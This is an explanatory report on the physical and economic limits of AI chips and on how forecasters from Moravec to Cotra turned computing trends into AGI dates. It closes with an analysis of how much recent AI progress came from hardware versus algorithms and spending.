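Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the energy of one operation on it, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number hundreds of times before fetching the next. Training an AI model allows a lot of reuse, but generating text for a single user allows much less.

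Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to send a bit along a wire, which depends on the wire's length, the voltage and the charge that each centimetre of wire takes up. Ho and colleagues found that this charge per centimetre had hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Distance also adds delay. At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 GHz, light in a vacuum travels only 16 cm per clock cycle, and signals in a chip's wires are slower.

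### Heat and the electricity bill

An H100 turns 700 watts into heat on 814 square millimetres of silicon. That is over ten times as much heat per unit of area as a 2,000-watt hotplate 20 cm across. A chip of the same size that was 100 times as fast, but no more efficient, would give off 70 kilowatts, far more than any cooling system in use could remove from that area. Chips therefore can't become much faster without becoming much more energy-efficient.

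Electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip were free, the total cost would fall only from $33,000 to $3,000, an 11-fold drop. Any further drop would require more efficient chips or cheaper power.

### The smallest workable transistor

A transistor's gate controls whether current flows. If the gate is too short, electrons tunnel past it and the transistor never fully switches off. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of the minimum gate length from 3 nm down to 0.5 nm, roughly the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the smallest transistors would be 2.5 to 15 nm across. On a current 3 nm process, gates are 48 nm apart. If transistors shrank to the minimum in both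 directions, 10 to 370 times as many would fit into the same area.

The industry plans to use very little of the room left before physical limits. The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projects that gate spacing will fall only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, transistor density would rise 1.6-fold in about 15 years.

The voltage can't fall much either. The energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut energy by a factor of 12. A theoretical calculation puts the minimum at 0.036 volts, but complex circuits would make too many errors at that voltage. Some engineers think the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, which would cut energy only by a factor of two. The roadmap assumes 0.6.

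### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one, and thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for the lost disorder. The minimum energy is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, this gives

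1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But one operation erases many bits, so it is fairer to compare the limit with the energy used to switch a single logic gate. That takes between 10^−16 and 10^−13 joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit.

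Ordinary chips can never get close to the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because at such low energies random thermal motion would keep flipping bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs between 10 and 350 times that minimum. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

### How much room ordinary silicon has left

Ho and colleagues estimated the best possible efficiency by adding up the energy used by transistors and by wires:

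energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of transistors switched (and of wires charged), C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length and V is the voltage. They gave each input a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation, and drew random values from these ranges to see how the results varied.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips, the kind used today. The paper assumes that the energy needed per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits, about 200 times what an H100 achieves. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain in efficiency is probably between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

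A 200-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as it has for leading AI chips, ordinary silicon would reach the limit around 2038. At the slower rate for computers in general, that would happen in the early 2040s. Chips may fall short of a 200-fold gain, because the calculation covers only the short wires around the arithmetic units and leaves out moving data to and from memory.

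The estimate also implies a minimum cost for computing. NVIDIA's GB300 can do the work an H100 does in five years for about $15,000, including electricity. At the efficiency limit, the electricity alone would cost $14.50. Computing on ordinary silicon can therefore become at most about 1,000 times cheaper than it is now, unless electricity gets cheaper.

### Did chips peak in 2018?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on short number formats, thinks the limits are much closer. He argues in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Even shorter formats would either save memory but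 reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory. He expects gains from better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Memory is central to his argument. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but a chip still has to bring in data from a distance, and larger memories are slower because they are farther away. He says designers could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip but could not supply them with data.

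He connects this to AGI by claiming that each equal step in AI performance takes exponentially more computing. Exponentially better GPUs used to provide that computing. Without them, spending has to grow exponentially, so he expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

The 2018 date is inconsistent with measured prices. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as its P100 did in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year. But this comparison favours the newer chip, because the P100 came out just before NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores.

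The V100 of 2017 is a fairer starting point, since it already had them. By 2025, 16-bit speed had risen about 20-fold, while launch prices had grown 15% to 23% a year, to three to five times their 2017 level. Speed per dollar therefore rose four- to sevenfold, or 19% to 27% a year, doubling every three to four years. That is well below the long-run rate of 41% a year, but it shows that speed per dollar did not peak in 2017. Three of the six features on Dettmers's list were also on sale before 2018, so they can't explain the gains since then.

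Google's chips have kept improving, as NVIDIA's have. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a 3,600-fold gain in the performance of Google's AI supercomputers over five generations. The machines have 36 times as many chips, so each chip is about 100 times as fast. This figure doesn't account for how much the chips cost.

Dettmers has a stronger case on memory, since memory bandwidth per dollar has grown far more slowly than computing speed. He may also be right about the future. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt the overall trend will last, because lower-precision numbers and multi-die chips are short-term solutions.

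But a slowdown in chips would rule out AGI only if AGI also needs more computing than better algorithms and larger budgets can provide. Dettmers defines AGI as including physical work, and part of his case is that training data for robots costs too much. That objection doesn't apply to an AGI that does only intellectual work. He does consider AI useful, and wrote a month later that agents should produce over 90% of code and text.

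### Fu's reply: existing chips are badly underused

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. He also works for Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so benefits from confidence in AI. In *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (Together AI, 2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that companies running finished models often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could therefore provide a large gain without new chips.

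Going from 20% to 40% use would give a factor of two, and NVIDIA's 1.9-fold gain from 4-bit training would bring the total to about four, or two doublings. Full use would bring the total to nearly ten, but it is impossible in practice. Like the features Dettmers lists, this gain is available only once.

The problem Dettmers describes also causes some of the low utilisation, since a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic. Dettmers and Fu debated this on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that control how a GPU does its work. If so, raising utilisation will take less expert labour, which is scarce.

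Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Companies trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, before clusters of over 100,000 of the newest GPUs were in use. AI can therefore keep improving for a year or two after chips stop improving. This lag delays the effect of a slowdown but doesn't change the physical limits.

### Ways past the limits

Ho and colleagues deliberately left several technologies out of their estimate. They are at very different stages of development.

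**Stacked chips** are already on sale. They include high-bandwidth memory and processors with extra memory stacked on them, which AMD has sold since 2022. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have shown transistors built on top of each other in research devices. Stacking shortens wires, which saves energy on moving data. But each layer costs money to make, and the heat from every layer has to escape through the same surface, so stacking improves density more than price.

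**Optical links** already carry data between racks, and manufacturers are now moving them into the same package as the chip. They save energy over longer distances but can't replace the finest wires on a chip, because their light has a wavelength of over 1,000 nm. Optical links therefore help most in large systems whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

**Analog computing** moves less data to and from memory by doing arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Each memory cell holds a number as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. In 2023 IBM researchers demonstrated a chip with 35 million such cells that ran speech-recognition models at up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about nine times the H100's peak at 16 bits. But according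 to NVIDIA, its digital Blackwell Ultra chip has since reached 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is nearly 14 trillion per joule at its rated power. Analog circuits are also noisy, and converting their results to digital form takes energy.

**Reversible computing** is the only one of these that could get below Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information. Its circuits charge and discharge slowly and recover most of the energy instead of losing it as heat. Running them more slowly reduces the loss, but more circuits are then needed to reach the same total speed. Researchers have built small test circuits that recover some energy, but no reversible processor competes with an ordinary one. Ho and colleagues note that reversible computing would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

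### Three paths to 2100

The two-year doubling cannot continue to 2100 on conventional principles. Even if chips were free, making computing 100 billion times cheaper would require cutting the energy per operation to about one nine-billionth of the H100's level. Each operation would then use less than a thirtieth of the energy needed to erase a single bit.

The three paths below show how much more computing a fixed budget, in constant dollars, would buy compared with the start of 2027. They include the cost of electricity and assume that its price stays the same. The last column shows what the work an H100 does in five years, which now costs about $15,000, would cost in 2100.

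| Path | Doubling time to 2045 | Doubling time after 2045 | Gain by 2045 | Gain by 2100 | Cost in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 years | 20 years | 23 times | 150 times | $100 |
| Middle | 3 years | 10 years | 64 times | 2,900 times | $5 |
| High | 2 years | 5 years | 500 times | 1 million times | 1.4 cents |

The low path starts at the slower of the two rates since the V100. After 2045 it falls to the pace at which single processors have improved since 2015. It needs no new kind of computing, and in 2100 chips would still be well short of the central estimate of silicon's limit. A long slump in chip research or a halt in factory building could cause this.

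The middle path starts at the faster rate seen since the V100 and then slows to doubling every ten years, about the pace that TSMC's plans imply for transistor density from 2025 to 2029. If electricity makes up half the cost in 2100, chips would have to be about six times as efficient as the central estimate allows. Ordinary silicon might barely reach that efficiency if the more optimistic inputs are right. Otherwise, analog computing or another new technology would have to provide part of the improvement.

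The high path continues the long-run trend for NVIDIA's chips until 2045, and by then it would have used up about half of the possible 1,000-fold gain. Going further would require reversible computing, or something equally unproven, to work on a large scale. Even if the chips were free, each operation would have to use a thousandth of the energy that ordinary silicon needs at its estimated limit.

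The middle path is the most reasonable for planning. Its first stage extends a rate that already excludes the one-time jump from Tensor Cores, and its second stage doesn't depend on a breakthrough. However, the rates after 2045 are judgements that no measurement can establish now. The high path is about 20 times the low one by 2045 and about 7,000 times by 2100.

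## How did earlier forecasters turn computing trends into a date for AGI, and were they right?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computing a brain does and when a machine that fast would become affordable. Several of their hardware forecasts came true roughly on time. But by most of these estimates, fast enough machines existed years before anyone could make them intelligent, so later forecasters also counted the computing needed to train an AI.

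### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began asking how much computing power human-level intelligence needs in the early 1970s, when his computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers then had. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), but nobody started such a project.

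He later based his estimate on the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job is fairly well understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

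The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 10^14. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about a thirtieth as fast as that estimate. He considered this a good fit because Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the check could hardly have failed.

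To get a date, he asked when such a machine would cost $1,000, reasoning that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do one person's work. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that last rate, suitable machines would arrive in the 2020s.

### Kurzweil's connections

Kurzweil based his figure of about 10^16 calculations per second on the number of connections between neurons. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10^16. By 2005 he also had estimates based on models of particular brain regions. Simulating 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which scales to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. A model of how the brain locates sounds gave an estimate of 10^14. He kept the higher figure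 of 10^16 to be cautious.

The table compares both men's hardware forecasts with what happened. For the $1,000 machines, it uses the peak 16-bit speed of $1,000 worth of a data-centre chip. This is generous to the forecasts, because Moravec had ordinary computers in mind.

| Forecast | Speed and price | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | 2004 |
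| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | not quite: $1,500 to $3,000 in 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 in a supercomputer | about 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 in a personal computer | about 2020 | no: over 100 times too expensive in 2026 |

The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which cost about $6 million. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in 2011. Kurzweil missed his date for personal computers because he expected price-performance to double every year. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second around 2040.

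Readers disagree about when Moravec expected the intelligence itself to arrive. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks forecasts of this kind. In the discussion under that essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes Moravec's 1988 book to mean roughly 2010 to 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter, Gwern, points out that Moravec treated cheap hardware as something researchers needed before they could start, and did not say how long the remaining work would take.

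### Carlsmith's review of the methods

The most careful estimate of the computing needed to match a brain's abilities is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a research funder, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections), and each receives about 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, so

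(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

If a signal only makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire, a computer can represent it with one addition. Eight bits of precision are probably enough, so the short number formats of AI chips would be adequate. Allowing for learning and more complicated neurons raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Much of the difference from Kurzweil comes from the signalling rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second for each connection, which is at least 200 times Carlsmith's rate. Carlsmith bases the lower rate on energy measurements. By one estimate, if neurons fired even 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

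He also considered three other methods:

- **Scaling up from a part whose function machines can imitate**, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex computes.
- **Using the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling.** The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
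- **Comparing communication inside the brain with communication inside computers.** AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way, but Carlsmith did not check the method closely.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Emulation, which copies the workings of a particular brain, could take much more computing power.

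Experts do not agree on any of these figures. Published estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^21. One of the highest is Dettmers's from 2015, ten years before he argued that chips were too close to their limits for AGI. Even Carlsmith's preferred range, 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of 10,000.

Hardware that could run a brain-like program was already available when Carlsmith wrote. A V100 could do about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17 for about $1 billion. But the program itself did not exist. Machine learning produces programs through training, which takes far more computing than running them. One image-recognition model that Carlsmith cites used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

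### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, built her forecast around that training cost. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model combines how much computing the training would need with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that need, the price of computing, and how much a developer would spend.

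As Epoch AI explains, Cotra used six "anchors", each a different estimate of how much computing it took to train the human brain. One counts all the computing a brain does from birth to age 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra was right to adjust this figure upwards by several powers of ten, because by 2023 GPT-4 had used about 20 times the raw amount and was not an AGI. Another anchor counts the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. A third assumes that the AI has about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

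The other three, to which she gave most weight, assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computing the model does in one second of thinking at human speed. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of work it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded. N is the number of attempts the model must learn from, which grows with its number of parameters. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought 2020 designs were less efficient. She put the number of parameters at about 3 × 10^14.

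The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. Learning to predict the next word gives feedback within a second, while learning to run a company might take years per attempt. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, so her central estimates for training compute ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

The middle one of these anchors has a central estimate of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, about a working day, that corresponds to 10^14 attempts:

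10^16 × 30,000 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the shortfall was about 3 × 10^11. If the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor g each year, the waiting-time formula becomes

t = ln(3 × 10^11) / ln g

According to Scott Alexander's reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected growth of about 3.6 times a year. If that rate held steady, the formula would give 21 years, or 2041. Her forecast centred on the 2050s because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that algorithms could reduce the requirement on this anchor by at most a factor of about 1,000, and that spending could not outgrow the economy for long. A date of 2050 implies average growth of 2.4 times a year.

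In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to new events.

### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 there were five years of data on the inputs to Cotra's forecast. Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 comparison, which draws on figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. She left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the total. Her large error was putting algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

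Cotra had based that estimate on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or efficiency had grown 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative AI. Later research suggested adjusting the rate upward instead, because progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and AlexNet's task was easy by then. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

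Replacing 30% with 200% raises growth from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year and moves the date in the worked example from 2041 to about 2032. With all the updated inputs, growth is 10.7 times a year and the date is 2031. Crox put the new figures into a related model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030.

Alexander takes this as support for Cotra's method, since correcting one number would have made a 2020 forecast look far-sighted. But the corrected date only matches what many forecasters now believe, and they may be wrong. The data show how fast the inputs grew, but they don't test the estimates of how much computing AGI requires. At growth of 10.7 times a year, the best models of 2026 would have about 10^29 FLOP of training in 2020 terms, a hundredth of the lowest of the three neural-network estimates. If AGI arrived tomorrow, all three would have been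 far too high.

Two earlier critics found the model's weak points. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on only one or two inputs, and noted how little work had gone into its treatment of algorithmic progress. His view that Moore's law was the most important input now looks wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

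### Does a brain say anything about a different design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. In his 2021 essay, he argued that the resources a brain uses are a poor guide to what a machine built on other principles needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers could get 20 watts of power. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, just as the aeroplane made extrapolations from earlier machines irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones first.

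Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used the anchors only to set limits on the date. That use is sensible because if evolution, which has no foresight, produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, engineers should eventually be able to do it with less.

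The researcher Carl Shulman defended using computing power to forecast AI progress because computing power had historically grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that faster hardware also leads to better software, because researchers can run more experiments and use methods that were previously too slow.

A chess experiment in the same discussion shows why this is hard to settle. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware seems to matter more. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software matters more, because the old program could not reach that level on any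 realistic machine. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy similarly argued that no amount of computing would turn ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and right to distrust the estimates of what AGI needs. His expectation of a new paradigm has held up less well. Alexander finds that AI has mostly kept improving predictably as computing grew. The main exception came in 2024, when developers began letting AI models reason at length before answering. Alexander considers this too small to be the break Yudkowsky had in mind. Still, Cotra's model did not measure this kind of improvement, so Yudkowsky deserves some credit for his prediction.

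### Ten probabilities multiplied

Some sceptics used computing costs to argue for a much later date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in Open Philanthropy's contest on AI forecasts. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, had advised chip companies and worked at OpenAI. The pair used the contest's demanding definition of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to include physical work and to require wide deployment by 2043.

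They listed ten things that must all happen and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
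| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%. Multiplying them is valid if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the steps before it. But any long list gives a low answer, and small errors in the same direction compound. Ten steps estimated at 80% each come to 11%, but if the true figure for each was 90%, the answer should have been 35%.

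Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. People who had invented AI able to do any job would have strong reasons to build chip factories, and would have AI to help design the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say they allowed for links between the steps, for example by assuming that factories and power plants would be built much faster than today.

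Their assumption about hardware progress has held up. They expected chips to improve by no more than about 100 times in 15 years, or 36% a year. That rate is between NVIDIA's growth in speed per dollar since 2017, which is 19% to 27% a year, and the long-run rate of 41%.

The low figure for running costs comes from their estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s and rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026. Matching their estimate would take 100,000 to a million of these chips, at $235,000 to $2.35 million an hour. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave the price far above $25 an hour. Matching Carlsmith's figure would take one H100 at full speed, or ten at the 10% of peak speed that is more typical of finished models. Ten cost about $24 an hour, which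 is already just under the limit.

The chip supply estimate depends on the same number. The forecasters thought 100,000 wafers would be easy to make and a billion nearly impossible. TSMC's 2026 budget for leading-edge factories pays for enough new capacity to make roughly a million wafers a year. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would take five or six weeks and a billion would take about 1,000 years.

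But computing is only part of the reason for their low total. If both computing steps had a 90% chance, the total would still be 4%. Also leaving out robots, which an AGI limited to intellectual work doesn't need, raises it to 7%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns algorithms, regulation and war. Raising the two steps on algorithms and learning to 90% as well brings the total to 25%, within the 10% to 45% range the contest's judges started from.

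### How well computing predicts AI

In 1998 Moravec claimed that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. Vision programs could follow a white line with a million instructions per second, and a road with a hundred million. Programs that read print or recognised speech had also improved in step with hardware. Progress since 2020 fits this pattern if we count increased spending on computers and more efficient use of them, as well as faster machines.

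Computing has been a much poorer guide to the date of AGI, because nobody knows how much computing AGI requires. This uncertainty matters less when growth is fast. If only chips improve, and computing doubles every two years, a 10,000-fold error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by 27 years. At the recent growth of 10.7 times a year, the same error shifts it by about four years. A forecast made today therefore depends less on estimates of the brain's computing power than Moravec's or Kurzweil's did, and more on how long spending can keep growing and algorithms improving at this pace.

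## How much of recent AI progress came from faster chips?

Better chips directly account for about a tenth of recent AI progress. Most of it came from better algorithms and companies spending more on computing. But researchers need computers to find better algorithms, and counting that contribution would raise the chips' share to perhaps a fifth.

### Dividing up the progress

Forecasters combine hardware and software into one quantity, effective compute: the amount of computing a model would have needed with the methods of some fixed year. It is the product of four factors:

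effective compute = M × P × T × A

M is the price of the chips used for training, P is their price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. A is how many times more efficient the algorithms are than those of the fixed year. If the chips run at full speed, the training compute is M × P × T.

Price-performance comes from published prices and specifications. Companies seldom reveal how many chips they used or for how long, so outsiders usually estimate training compute directly. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took

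6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the amount of computation that models from different years needed to reach the same ability. When a developer keeps these numbers secret, outsiders have to guess them.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, a factor that grows g-fold a year accounts for ln g / ln G of that growth.

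Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs with later data put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, which makes the combined growth about 15-fold. The price-performance of NVIDIA's chips has improved 1.41-fold a year over the long run. On these figures, measured on a log scale, better chips account for ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 21% of the growth in training compute and ln 1.41 / ln 15 = 13% of the combined growth from compute and algorithms.

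| Factor | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.41-fold | 13% | 10% |
| More spending and longer runs | 3.5-fold | 47% | 37% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold or 6-fold | 41% | 53% |

With price-performance growing anywhere from 30% to 49% a year, the chips' share in the threefold case is between 10% and 15%.

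### Training compute outgrew Moore's law

Faster chips used to matter far more. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, or grew 48% a year. The computing power a dollar could buy grew at about that rate, so researchers could keep up with this trend on a constant budget.

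Around 2010, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to take over the field. Training compute then doubled about every six months, or grew more than fourfold a year. A separate group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These models started with 100 to 1,000 times the training compute of ordinary models, and their compute doubled every ten months. This growth rate is less certain because Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 such models and used judgement to decide which ones belonged in the group.

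Earlier estimates of how fast training compute was growing disagreed widely. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a later analysis found that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Both used little data and treated ordinary and very large models as one trend.

Training compute kept growing rapidly for at least a few more years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, over 60 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. That is growth of about 4.4 times a year.

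The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If price-performance rose 1.41-fold, better chips accounted for 36% of this growth and higher spending for the rest. The computation used in a single training run can grow faster than the world's stock only if runs use a larger share of it or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

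### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold estimate may be too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the researchers linked them into one scale:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

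C is a model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. Fitting all the results together gives every model a value of C, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. C is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

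They then related ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in ability from extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta used the same methods and data throughout each family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

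exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9 per year

or about sixfold. But the answer depends heavily on which family supplies k. The first two families give fivefold and fourfold, and the third gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from no progress to 50-fold a year.

### Anthropic's models used less computing than outsiders thought

In December 2026 it became clear that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI abilities.

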